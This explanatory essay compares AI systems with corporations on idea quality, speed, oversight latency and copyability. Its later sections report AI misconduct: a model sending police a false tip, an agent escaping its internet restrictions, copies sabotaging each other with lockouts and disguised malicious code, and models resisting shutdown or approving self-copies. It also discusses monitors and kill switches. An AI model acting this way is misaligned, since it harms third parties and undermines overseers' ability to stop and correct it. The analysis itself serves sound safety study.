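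| Group size | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 111 | 108 | 104 |
| 10 | 131 | 122 | 110 |
| 100 | 150 | 135 | 116 |
| 1,000 | 165 | 146 | 121 |
| 1,000,000 | 197 | 169 | 131 |

At r = 0.5, 100 people do about as well as 16 independent ones, and even 1,000 do worse than 100 independent ones. The quality of the group's best idea also varies more, with a standard deviation of about 15 points instead of 9, because on some problems everybody does badly.

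This matters for AI because copies of one model have had the same training and probably think more alike than human colleagues do. If their correlation were 0.9, a million copies would do no better than ten independent thinkers of the same ability. Whoever runs them can reduce the correlation, for example by giving copies different material to read, telling each to try a different approach, or mixing models from several developers.

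But AI developers can also raise the ability of every copy at once, which companies can hardly do with people. If a single copy's ordinary idea scored 150, that copy alone would match our 100 independent people. So on problems that can't be split into parts, improving each copy's thinking should matter more than adding copies, at least once there are a few hundred.

### Someone has to recognise the best idea

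So far we have assumed that the group can always tell which of its ideas is best. Miles notes that judging an idea is often easier than having it, and anyone can see that a rocket has exploded. But building rockets to see which ones explode is an expensive way to compare designs, and spotting the flaw in the blueprints takes almost the same skills as designing a rocket that works.

Suppose a manager chooses the idea that looks best to her, but misjudges each one by a random amount with a standard deviation of 20. Sometimes she will pick a mediocre idea that she overrated. Her errors multiply the group's gain by 20/√(20² + 20²), or about 0.71, so with 100 independent people she reaches 135 instead of 150. If their ideas also have a correlation of 0.5, she reaches only about 120, which four independent people could reach with a perfect judge.

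A manager may also be unable to see what makes the very best ideas good, which is a worse problem than random errors. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by the AI company DeepMind, played Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world. One commentator thought its 37th move in the second game was a mistake, but it turned out to be more or less the winning move. Miles argues that a company of human Go players would never have made that move, and that the people in charge would have turned it down even if somebody had suggested it.

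This limits how smart an organisation can be. If a manager can't tell ideas above 140 apart and chooses among them at random, her choices will never average more than about 147, even with a billion people sending her suggestions. She does even worse if the best ideas look like nonsense to her and she rejects everything above 140.

A company could run an internal prediction market, where employees bet on questions such as whether a product will ship on time, and the odds combine what they know. Yudkowsky says extremely few companies do this, perhaps because the forecasts embarrass overconfident managers. Such markets also work only for events that people can check fairly soon, and he knows of no similar method for combining people's judgement about strategy. He also observes that a company's share price often falls sharply after it does something stupid. In those cases, investors could apparently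 recognise a bad idea that the board had just approved.

### Can better tools remove the ceiling?

Sebastian Benthall is much more optimistic about organisations. In *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity*, he argues that many of them already have more than human intelligence and are working to increase it. He counts an organisation's computers as part of it, which greatly affects the argument.

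Luke Muehlhauser had told Benthall that organisations don't qualify as superintelligent, because they are not better than people at most of the things people do, such as composing music. He also said that human brains have to fit inside skulls, whereas an AI could fill a warehouse. Benthall replies that an oil company has no need to compose music, and that we should judge it by the skills its goals require. He adds that many companies already own warehouses full of computers. He gives the example of the pharmacy chain CVS, which records what customers buy when they swipe their loyalty cards and searches the data for better ways to stock its shelves and set its prices, a task no individual could do.

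The people who replied to his post disagreed about how much this proves. One pointed out that the staff of the nearest McDonald's probably couldn't work out how to run a restaurant from scratch, but can reliably produce a decent hamburger by following instructions from headquarters. This is an achievement of organisation, though it mostly makes ordinary work dependable. Another wrote that organisations "do more, not better" because they depend on the competence of their members, who communicate very slowly. The second commenter estimated that speech and reading carry at most 60 bits per second, while the optic nerve carries about ten million.

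A bit of speech can mean much more than a bit of raw vision, so the comparison is rough. Still, it helps explain why a thousand people in an office don't add up to one enormous mind. A reader of AISafety.info's article on corporations objects that a sufficiently clever arrangement of ordinary minds might imitate a greater one. That is possible in principle, since a brain consists of neurons that aren't intelligent individually. But nobody knows how to arrange people this way, and they would have to communicate by talking.

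Benthall's best argument is that organisations improve the tools they use to improve themselves. Programmers at a software company, for example, use a program to track bugs, and when they improve it, all their later work goes a little faster, including further work on the program. One critic answered that the outcome depends on how many further improvements each one leads to. If every insight produces 0.9 further insights on average, one insight starts a chain that adds up to ten (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on) and dies out. If it produces 1.1, the chain grows without limit. The critic thought that companies were far below 1, mainly because they can't redesign their employees' brains. Benthall thought that training and better communication did change the human part of the organisation, but neither had measurements to support their view.

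Yudkowsky's example of an imaginary Go company in 2010 supports part of Benthall's view, because a real company beat one of the world's best players six years later. DeepMind, which Google owned, did it by writing a program, AlphaGo, and its engineers could divide up that work as Boeing's divide up an airliner. An organisation can therefore get past a task it can't divide if it can build a machine to do the task. But AlphaGo chose the 37th move, which none of DeepMind's staff would have chosen. If companies have no clear ceiling because they can build machines that think better than people, we have reason to expect more from AI than from companies. One of the replies to Benthall makes much the same point, that a corporation would become superintelligent by having superintelligent computers.

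### What AI can now do that groups of people could not

Miles used the strategy game StarCraft to show that a team of fairly good players loses to one excellent player. He chose it because people could still beat computers at it. It has no longer been a safe example since 2019, when DeepMind's program AlphaStar reached the game's top league. His point about teams of people still holds, but few games remain in which the best player is human.

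Mathematics is a more important case. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is a claim about where a certain function equals zero. The positions of these zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. In August 2026 Anthropic set an unreleased version of its AI model Claude to work on the hypothesis. Claude failed to prove it but raised the proportion of zeros known to obey it from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, released a proof he had found with Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several different checking programs.

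Alpöge's part was substantial. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of an easier analogue of the hypothesis. One step of that proof needs calculus, which fails when the argument is applied to whole numbers. Alpöge says he had the idea of replacing this step with a series of transformations, and Claude then determined how many the proof needed. He credits Claude with the crucial steps and says it "far outpaced me" near the end.

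AI had human help in proving the hypothesis. But generations of mathematicians, many of them brilliant and all free to build on each other's work, had tried for 167 years and failed. That was about as large a search for the best human idea as anyone has made. One mathematician working with Claude then succeeded, which is strong evidence that Claude added more than another human-level suggestion. We can't tell from this how much of its contribution was better thinking and how much was trying more approaches than people have time for.

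A person may also have found a proof. On the same day, another mathematician released a 900-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked without AI. TechRadar's *Claude may have cracked a $1 million math problem* reports that several people have since used AI to help identify possible problems in the draft. If Masullo can repair it, people were able to prove the hypothesis without AI, though only slightly before AI could.

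The proof also shows how an organisation can get round the limit on recognising good ideas. Alpöge admits that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out. He has also said that the Lean code is "full of garbage", as Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports, and that much of it may prove unnecessary. A committee that had to follow the argument before accepting it would not have accepted it yet, but programs could check the proof without anyone following it. People still had to confirm that the statement at the top of the code was the Riemann hypothesis, which is a far smaller job than following the proof.

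Cruder filters can help as well. In an earlier session on the hypothesis, whose record Anthropic has published, one copy of Claude coordinated other copies for 54 hours and sent them written briefs. In each brief, the coordinator asked for any argument to be tested on a similar case where the hypothesis is known to be false. An argument that also "proved" the false case had to contain a mistake, so the coordinator could reject it without finding the mistake.

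Few of the decisions that make companies powerful come with tests like these. No program can check whether buying a rival is a good idea, and the company may not find out for ten years. Williams says the ability to solve problems that come with tests may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding, so the same models might struggle to plan a wedding. Even if it does extend to business, an AI system that advises a board is limited by what the directors can recognise as good advice. They could remove that limit by letting the system make the decisions, but then they would have no way to stop a bad plan that they didn't understand.

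## How much does speed separate AI from a corporation?

A plan that nobody understands is less dangerous if it unfolds slowly, because people may see the damage starting and step in. Companies usually leave time for this because they seldom do anything quickly, even though they get through a huge amount of work. Engineers call the amount of work a system completes in a given time its throughput, and the time it takes to complete one piece its latency.

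A bakery with ten ovens can bake ten times as many loaves an hour as a bakery with one, so it has ten times the throughput. But the two have the same latency, because a customer who wants a loaf made from scratch has to wait just as long at either one for the dough to rise and bake.

Office work has chains like this too. An insurer with a thousand clerks can settle far more claims than an insurer with ten, but a disputed claim still goes from a clerk to an assessor, then to a lawyer, then to a manager, and each has to read what the last one wrote. Arbital summarizes this as "speed does not parallelize". In practice a company is often slower than one person would be, because the file spends most of its time waiting on somebody's desk, and a claim that needs five hours of attention can easily take five weeks.

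### Amdahl's law

The computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 how severely such chains limit the benefit of adding processors to a computer. The same arithmetic works for people:

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

Here s is the share of the job that must be done in sequence, and n is the number of workers. Suppose a job would take one person 100 days, and a fifth of it consists of steps that each depend on the one before. The company can split the other 80 days of work among as many people as it likes.

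| Workers | Days needed | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 |
| 4 | 40 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 28 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 20.8 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | 20.1 | 5.0 |

The job always takes at least 20 days, so adding workers can make it at most five times faster. The real speedup would be smaller, because the formula assumes that people divide the other 80 days of work perfectly and spend no time coordinating.

A company can do little about the 20 days, since people all think at roughly the same speed. AI developers can use better chips and software to speed up every step of a model's work, including the steps that have to happen in sequence. One AI worker that was ten times as fast as a person would finish the job in ten days, sooner than any number of people could. A hundred such workers would need about two days.

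### The argument from speed

Miles thinks slowness is a big part of what makes companies controllable, because even governments can sometimes move fast enough to deal with them. Arbital adds that a company's competitors, trading partners and regulators run at the same speed as the company, because they too consist of people.

Suppose a chemicals firm decides to dump its waste in a river. It has to find a contractor, get the papers signed and run lorries for months. That gives a neighbour time to notice dead fish, a newspaper time to print a photograph, and a judge time to order the firm to stop. If an AI system could do something equally harmful in an afternoon, it would finish before the newspaper or the judge could act.

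Speed could also magnify a small lead over competitors. In Arbital's example, one AI project is two months ahead of the next when its system starts to think much faster than people. If the system thought a thousand times faster, it could do about 167 years of human thinking in those two months. This is the weaker part of the argument, because it counts only thinking time, and a lead in thinking helps much less if the next step is a six-month experiment.

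The argument also depends on the other side staying slow. Governments and competitors can use AI too, and an AI monitor can read another system's output as fast as the system writes it. So speed is most dangerous when only one side has it, or when the response has to wait for a person. Roughly speaking:

damage before a stop = damage per hour × (hours to notice + hours to decide + hours to halt)

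Companies have mostly caused damage at a human pace, and people have mostly been able to respond at a similar pace. AI can cause damage much faster, so responses have to speed up by a similar factor to keep the total damage the same.

### How fast AI worked in 2026

Jarred Sumner created Bun, a program that developers use to run JavaScript. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he used Claude to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust, which prevents many of the memory errors that had been causing crashes. The work took 11 days, and Sumner was the only engineer supervising it. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. Sumner works at Anthropic, which makes Claude and owns Bun, so he is not a neutral judge. But the programmer Simon Willison (2026) inspected his own installation of Claude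 Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and found good evidence that it was already running on the new version.

Finishing in eleven days instead of a year is about 33 times faster, but most of that gain came from running many copies of Claude at once. About 64 copies ran at a time, day and night, for a total of almost 17,000 hours. Three engineers would work perhaps 6,000 hours in a year. The copies may have spent nearly three times as many hours as people would have, partly because at least two of them reviewed every change. In theory, 64 engineers could have finished in about 12 working days, but no company has 64 spare engineers who already know the code, and they couldn't have divided the work perfectly.

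Bun also illustrates Amdahl's law, because the first draft took about a day but becoming confident enough to release it took months. The copies had added more than 750,000 lines by four in the afternoon on 4 May, the first day in the project's log, but none of the code worked yet. They had to clear about 16,000 compiler errors and get the program to start before they could do much testing, and then get it through its tests. This took most of the time until Sumner merged the code into the main project on 14 May. Eight weeks later, ordinary users could still get it only as a preview. By then his team had been through eleven rounds of security review and fixed 19 faults that the translation had introduced.

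METR, an organisation that tests AI models, tracks how long a task they can complete, though people sometimes quote its results as a measure of speed. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced this measure, the "time horizon", in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They define it as the time people typically take on tasks that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year. Models can therefore manage longer tasks, but the measure doesn't track how fast they work. A task that takes a person ten hours might take a model with a ten-hour horizon twenty minutes or two days.

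The trend seems solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tried. The horizons were less certain, and a systematic error in the human completion times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Longer horizons can still make work faster, because an agent that handles longer tasks waits for people less often. Suppose a job would take a person 40 hours, and an agent does each hour's worth of work in three minutes. If the agent has to wait an hour for a supervisor to check each hour's worth, the job takes 42 hours, which is longer than the person would take. If the supervisor checks only after every ten hours' worth, and each check still takes an hour, the job takes six hours, but the supervisor has four chances to catch a mistake instead of 40.

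### How long people take to stop a mistake

On 18 July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages, and that the model's instructions did not rule out submitting forms. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police nine days after that. The police called the delay unacceptable. They had not known about the tip because their website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it (Anderson 2026, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*). One false tip did little harm, but a system that sent one every minute would have sent more than 100,000 before Anthropic noticed.

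OpenAI responded much faster in September, when an agent in training found a gap in its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*, an AI monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person started looking into it three minutes later. But the run did not stop automatically as intended, and staff were confused about whether it should. Someone ended it by hand two and a half hours later.

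OpenAI has since introduced a central system for stopping jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* gives a limit of 35 seconds between a decision to intervene and the end of the model's output. Every job has an identification number, which the software that runs the model checks before producing more output. This works even if the job's own code is faulty or does not respond to the order to stop, as NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* explains.

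The 35 seconds cover only the time to halt, the last term in the formula. Noticing and deciding can take far longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports the targets that OpenAI announced in August. An alert should go out within 30 minutes of a concern coming up, and a pause should follow if staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. At their fastest, Sumner's copies wrote 1,300 lines of code a minute, which comes to about 760 lines in 35 seconds and 78,000 in the hour that those two steps could take.

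This is a strong reason to let monitors stop a job without asking anyone, which OpenAI's system allows when an alert is serious enough, though false alarms will interrupt useful work. But halting a job cannot take back a message that a model has already sent or stop a copy running on somebody else's computers, so it is important to limit what a model can access in the first place. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes training the company's most advanced models with no live internet access, and accepts that its safety requirements slow down releases.

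### Work that fast thinking can't hurry

Sceptics of the speed argument reply that projects often have to wait for things other than thinking. Builders usually allow concrete about four weeks to reach its design strength. Doctors testing a drug have to wait to see whether the patients get better, planning officials have a backlog, and customers are slow to switch suppliers.

Suppose that five of the 20 sequential days in the earlier example are spent waiting for a laboratory result. A hundred AI workers, each ten times as fast as a person, would need 6.6 days instead of 2.1. They would be about three times as fast as a company with a hundred staff, rather than ten times. However fast they could think, the job would still take at least five days.

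AI research is a useful test because it mixes coding with experiments and human judgement. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* says that people are still central to the company's research. It also reports that the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents could complete alone rose from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from company data of this kind that real work is much messier than benchmark tasks, and that forecasts based on benchmarks are becoming less accurate. He is probably right that benchmarks overstate what AI can do, but a success rate that doubles in seven months is rising fairly quickly.

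METR has also investigated how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Under Amdahl's law, AI would double the overall pace if it made half of the work instant and left the other half untouched, which would fit the sceptics' view. But METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, though outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

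Physical bottlenecks are real, but AI can also reduce the waiting they cause without making any single experiment faster. If better planning lets a laboratory learn as much from ten rounds of week-long experiments as it would have from twenty, it saves ten weeks. It may be able to replace some rounds with simulations.

Harm that requires new physical things or many people's agreement happens more slowly. An AI system building a weapons factory would need land, machinery and a power supply, and inspectors could visit the site during construction. Taking over an industry by offering better products would take years, because customers change their habits slowly. The delay protects people only if somebody is watching. The false tip, for example, sat in the police website's records for weeks while nobody was looking for it.

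Bottlenecks do much less to slow harm done through computers, such as breaking into networks, emptying bank accounts or spreading stolen data. Even simple software can do this kind of damage quickly. In 2012 a faulty trading program lost the American firm Knight Capital more than $400 million in about 45 minutes, because the markets it traded on were automated too.

Some physical harm can be just as fast if the equipment it needs already exists. A power station takes years to build, but an intruder in its control system might shut it down in minutes. The same goes for automated factories and armed drones. Companies have a good commercial reason to connect more of their equipment to AI and to let AI handle approvals that used to wait for a manager. Each time they do, they remove a delay in which the manager might have noticed a problem.

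## What changes when workers can be copied?

A company that lets AI handle its managers' approvals doesn't need a different AI for each manager, since copies of one model can do all of their jobs at once. People can't be copied, so a baker who wants a second shop has to find someone else to run it, spend months teaching him, and accept that his bread will be a little different. If she could copy herself, she could open a hundred shops as fast as she could find the premises, and they would all make the same bread, with the same mistakes.

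### A firm made of copies

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *What fully automated firms will look like*, assumes AI that can do basically anything a person can, and imagines a company in which it does every job, including the chief executive's. He thinks people pay too much attention to how clever each AI will be, and too little to what many AIs could do together because they are software. Patel is only 25% sure that his account roughly describes how such firms will work, so it is better read as a list of possibilities than as a forecast.

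Most simply, a firm could copy good workers. Google could run a million copies of an AI as good as its best engineer, with that engineer's judgement and knowledge of the company's systems. The firm would pay for the training once and spread the cost over all the copies, so it could afford to train them in far more subjects than any person has time to learn. It could also copy a whole team that worked well together and assign the copies to a thousand projects. Patel imagines copies of one AI chief executive replacing Google's 30,000 middle managers. He calls this AI "mega-Sundar", after Google's current chief executive, Sundar Pichai.

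The copies would then merge what they learn. A human chief executive knows the company mostly through filtered reports, whereas mega-Sundar could absorb every customer's complaint and every engineer's decision. Patel expects copies to rarely misunderstand each other because they would exchange internal representations directly instead of using words. Developers can already let agents share what they learn in cruder ways, such as by saving notes to a shared file. But merging would spread mistakes as easily as knowledge. Patel also suggests in a footnote that AI firms may want to keep some limit on communication, because having to put an idea into a few words forces the speaker to work out what matters.

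For routine jobs, the firm would use distillation, training a smaller, cheaper model to imitate a larger one. One version might contain knowledge of every component in a data centre, and another might only answer customers' questions. Patel expects these versions to differ more in their skills than in their general knowledge, because facts take up very little space in a model.

A company could spend the money it saves on more thinking by the AI that runs it. Patel suggests that Google might sensibly spend $100 billion a year running mega-Sundar, or $500,000 for each of the roughly 200,000 people he says Google employs. He argues that a single strategic insight could be worth billions, and imagines mega-Sundar using five spare minutes to evaluate 1,000 alternative strategies.

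This is probably the weakest part of Patel's account. A thousand strategies help much less if they resemble each other, as the correlation formula showed, and somebody still has to recognise the best one. If the same model both invents the strategies and simulates how customers will respond, any mistake in how it models customers will make the same bad strategies look good every time. More computing won't correct that mistake, though real customers' responses will eventually reveal it. Patel accepts that a firm has to check its internal planning against real profits and losses.

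He also thinks the principal-agent problem would disappear inside the firm, because every copy would want what the firm wants. But he expects it to get worse between the firm and its shareholders, who would know no more than they do now while the AI running their company knew everything. The second prediction seems more likely to be right than the first, which depends on copies of one model having the same goals.

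### Why companies hardly evolve

Patel takes his boldest idea, that automated firms would evolve, from the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen. Companies differ widely in efficiency, and the differences last for years. In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, Branwen asks why the best companies don't reproduce until their descendants run every industry. He answers that evolution needs variation, inheritance and selection, and that companies lack inheritance.

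| | Companies run by people | Firms made of software |
|---|---|---|
| Variation | Plenty | Only if someone makes the copies differ |
| Inheritance | Weak, because people and habits don't copy well | Almost perfect, because files do |
| Selection | Bankruptcy, which can take decades | Bankruptcy, plus internal trials that could take days |

When a large company spins off a division, the new company may have none of what made its parent good. Branwen says there is no "corporate DNA" to pass on. He contrasts this with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself to play Go and chess. Any copy plays as well as the original, and engineers can adjust one copy and keep the change if it helps. He also claims that, new technology aside, the average company is little more efficient than it was 50 years ago. He gives no measurements, and the claim would be hard to test because adopting new technology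 is a large part of managing a company well.

Yudkowsky had made much the same argument in 2007 in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, which compares companies to stars. A star that burns longer is more likely to be there when we look up, but it doesn't make later stars burn longer. Bankruptcy likewise removes bad companies without making new ones any better.

A simple version of the mathematics shows how much inheritance matters:

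gain per generation = share inherited × (average of the parents − average of everyone)

Suppose companies have an average quality of 100, with a standard deviation of 20, and the better half, which averages about 116, starts all the companies of the next generation. If new companies inherit all of this advantage, the next generation also averages about 116, but if they inherit only a tenth of it, the average is about 101.6. After ten generations, the average has risen by about 160 points with full inheritance and about 16 points with one-tenth inheritance, as long as the standard deviation is kept at 20.

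Yudkowsky points out that machines which copied themselves perfectly wouldn't evolve, because selection needs differences to act on. Selection among a million identical copies of one AI manager would therefore produce no gain. Merging everything the copies learn would also make them more alike. A firm that wanted to evolve would have to create variation on purpose and preserve it long enough to see what worked.

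Branwen, in *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*, suggests that a firm might start with a standard department of AIs, such as a programmer, a manager, a secretary, and finance and legal specialists. It would copy the department wherever it needed a new unit, make random changes to each copy, and keep whichever performed best. Nobody would need to know why one group worked better than another, which is useful because people often can't explain what makes a team good.

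One reader of Yudkowsky's post objected that companies can copy each other's successful ideas without reproducing. Another replied that very few American manufacturers had adopted statistical quality control, though its advocates had promoted it since the 1930s. Both have a point, because imitation works for things outsiders can see, such as self-service shops, and much less well for what experienced staff know but can't easily explain. A copied AI department would have both the original's visible practices and its hard-to-explain knowledge.

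Faster evolution would not necessarily improve behaviour, because selection favours whatever the firm measures. If an insurer keeps the departments that close claims most quickly, it may keep those that reject every difficult claim without reading it. Human companies have this problem too, but they copy their own practices poorly, which slows the spread of bad habits as well as good ones. Bankruptcy is a blunt correction. Branwen describes it as a single bit of information, alive or dead, to cover billions of decisions. A company that harms people can also avoid bankruptcy as long as it stays profitable.

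Branwen is less sure than Patel that fully automated firms would win. When Patel interviewed him in August 2024, Branwen expected AI to be too short-sighted for long-term strategy, so a firm led by a human visionary could beat one without. AI agents can now finish far longer tasks than they could then, but none has yet had time to carry out a ten-year business plan.

### When every copy makes the same mistake

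Copying a worker also copies her blind spots. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 claims to settle, and each has a 2% chance of going wrong. If the mistakes are independent, about 200 claims will go wrong, and the number will hardly ever fall outside 150 to 250. If every copy makes the same mistake or none does, there is a 98% chance that no claims go wrong and a 2% chance that all 10,000 do. The average is still 200, but an insurer that relies on copies could go bankrupt with no earlier errors to warn it.

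Real copies fall between these extremes. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had copies of small open models bet on which of two answers to a question was true. Ten copies of one model together did no better than one copy alone. Their errors had a correlation of 0.70, which made the ten equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Using 40 copies didn't help, and at that correlation even a million would be equivalent to no more than 1.43.

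Much of the similarity came from the stage of training that teaches a model to give the kinds of answer people prefer. In one model this stage raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.75, though it also raised accuracy from about 68% to 78%. So training that improves each copy can also reduce the gain from combining many of them. Mixing two model families raised the value of ten agents to about 2.2 independent forecasters, and giving copies different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, helped almost as much. The questions were about popular misconceptions, which may have made the errors look more alike than they would on ordinary work.

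People think alike too, but in one study copies of an AI model gave matching answers more often than people did. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked people and 16 AI models to name something from a broad category, such as a city. Two copies of a model agreed 72% of the time when rewarded for giving the same answer, compared with 31% for two people. When rewarded for giving different answers, copies still agreed 27% of the time, compared with 3.5% for people. The models' written reasoning often showed that they understood the task and were looking for an obscure answer, but two copies could settle on the same one.

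Copies that all expect the same file name or the same meeting place will spend less time coordinating. Their similarity is a disadvantage when a firm wants its workers to try different approaches, for example when searching for new drugs or for flaws in a bridge design.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes similar conformity on more realistic tasks. When 30 agents started building a game at the same time, 18 gave their branch, a separate line of work on the code, the same name. When the company asked another group to each create something impressive, over half chose a ray tracer, which draws realistic images by following rays of light, or a compiler that can translate its own code. Although these agents could talk to each other, those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

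Sometimes the conformity was wasteful. Agents sharing a computer system with limited capacity all began resubmitting their jobs many times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117.

Anthropic's agents also did badly at a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. If a copy can be sure that its opponent will do whatever it does, it should cooperate, because the only possible results are that both cooperate or both betray. The agents could communicate, and they all settled on the same strategy, but it led them to betray each other at the same time and lowered their total reward.

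To cooperate, agents that behave alike must also take that likeness into account when they choose, and current models may not do this reliably. Ballestero and colleagues told some models that they were playing against an identical copy. The models discussed this in their reasoning, but on average it hardly changed the results.

Anthropic expects agents to vary more in real use, because they will have different histories and some will come from other developers. It still expects agents facing the same situation to behave more alike than people would. This uniformity has one benefit for supervisors. If an auditor finds an AI misreading a clause about flood damage, one correction may fix every copy, whereas correcting a human clerk fixes only that clerk's mistake.

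### Why testing one copy isn't enough

A developer can't always predict what a thousand copies will do by testing one, because the copies influence each other and the result can depend on how many there are. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied this with a simple game in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. For each game, they drew two copies at random from a group and had each choose one of two words. Each copy gained 100 points if the words matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each copy remembered only its last five games, but after enough games almost every group agreed on one word.

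Groups of copies sometimes strengthened a slight initial preference, developed one that no copy had shown alone, or even reversed the original preference. When copies of Meta's Llama 3.1 model chose between "straight" and "gay", a single copy leaned towards "straight", but groups of six or more leaned towards "gay".

Larger groups were also more predictable. Copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o had to choose between "White" and "African", and started out with no real preference:

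| Copies in the group | Chance of settling on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 60% |
| 10 | 72% |
| 100 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

In a small group, luck in the first few games decides which word the group settles on, because all the copies soon remember the same one. In a large group, the luck averages out, so a slight tendency in how copies respond to their memories pushes every run toward the same word. The group size needed to make the outcome certain ranged from two copies to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

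Flint and colleagues mostly ran simulations based on each model's measured responses, and choosing a word out of context is much simpler than running a company. It is also harmless for a group to settle on "African". But the same thing could happen with a choice that matters. If copies in a claims department learn from each other how strictly to read a policy, ten copies in a trial might settle on a lenient reading as often as a strict one, while a department of a thousand might settle on the strict one every time. To find out, the insurer would have to test the department at full size, or at least at several sizes.

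### One agent or many?

So far we have counted copies as separate workers, but there are other ways to count them. In an example from *How to Count AIs*, someone asks an AI agent to speed up a home internet connection, and the agent makes seventeen copies of itself to help. There is one agent if we count models and eighteen if we count running copies. Agents from other developers then join in, and if they all pursue the same aim, it might make sense to count them as part of the same agent too.

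Agents are even harder to count when they merge or change gradually. Over the years, an agent may get a new model, new instructions and new memories until nothing of the original remains, as in the puzzle of the Ship of Theseus, whose crew replace its planks one by one. If two copies do different work for a year and then pool their memories, it is unclear whether either has survived, or whether the resulting agent should be held responsible for what each did.

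*How to Count AIs* proposes counting AIs by their goals, and explains why using identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever Betty does something wrong, people blame Anna. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna does nothing to deter Betty, so we need to treat them as two agents. But suppose both are content as long as either of them gets what she wants. Then Anna will happily confess to Betty's crimes and give Betty all her money before a court can seize it. To deter these twins, the law would have to treat them as one agent and punish both.

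Two copies of the same model can pursue different goals, even though they have the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. The weights give both copies the same character, but that character can lead to different goals in different circumstances. The copies may have different instructions, as with the two that negotiated a milk contract for opposite sides. They may also have different memories. A copy that has spent a month on one project may treat finishing it as more important than a fresh copy would.

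The third cause is less obvious. Two copies can conflict even when their goals are worded identically, because some goals refer to whoever holds them. Philosophers call these goals indexical. A woman who wants to climb Kilimanjaro isn't satisfied when her friend climbs it. If her exact double also wants to climb it and the expedition has one place left, the two become rivals. Similarly, an AI trained to be helpful might want to be the one that helps the user, rather than just wanting the user to get help. Two copies with that goal could compete for a customer like salesmen on commission.

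Anthropic has seen copies of a model fight, though over conflicting instructions rather than indexical goals. It told three copies of one model to translate the same program, each into a different programming language, and didn't tell them about each other. The copies soon assumed somebody was obstructing them on purpose. They locked each other out of accounts, wrote scripts to shut down each other's programs, and disguised malicious code as someone else's work. With two older models, most runs ended by force or never settled. With the newer Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, sometimes after one copy had locked the others out and then let them back in.

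Copies can also care about each other's survival. *How to Count AIs* cites an experiment in which Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, told models that the computer about to shut down held their only copy. Models that already resisted shutdown then resisted more, which suggests that the existence of other copies had mattered to them.

How a model regards its copies seems to depend heavily on training. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, started with five models that almost never described an identical copy as "me". They trained versions of each on short statements about what "I" refers to that didn't mention what the model should want or do. Versions that learned to identify with their weights called an identical copy "me" 70% of the time. The figure was 80% for versions that learned to identify with their goal and zero for those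 that learned to identify with one running process.

The training also affected the choices the models made in written scenarios. The original models agreed 47% of the time to let their developer delete them and give their work to an identical copy. Versions that identified with their weights agreed 74% of the time, and those that identified with their goal agreed 95% of the time. This could help a developer who wants to shut a copy down, but versions that identified with their weights were also more willing to make copies of themselves, approving a pointless duplicate 53% of the time against 15% for the original models. A model might act differently if it could really copy itself.

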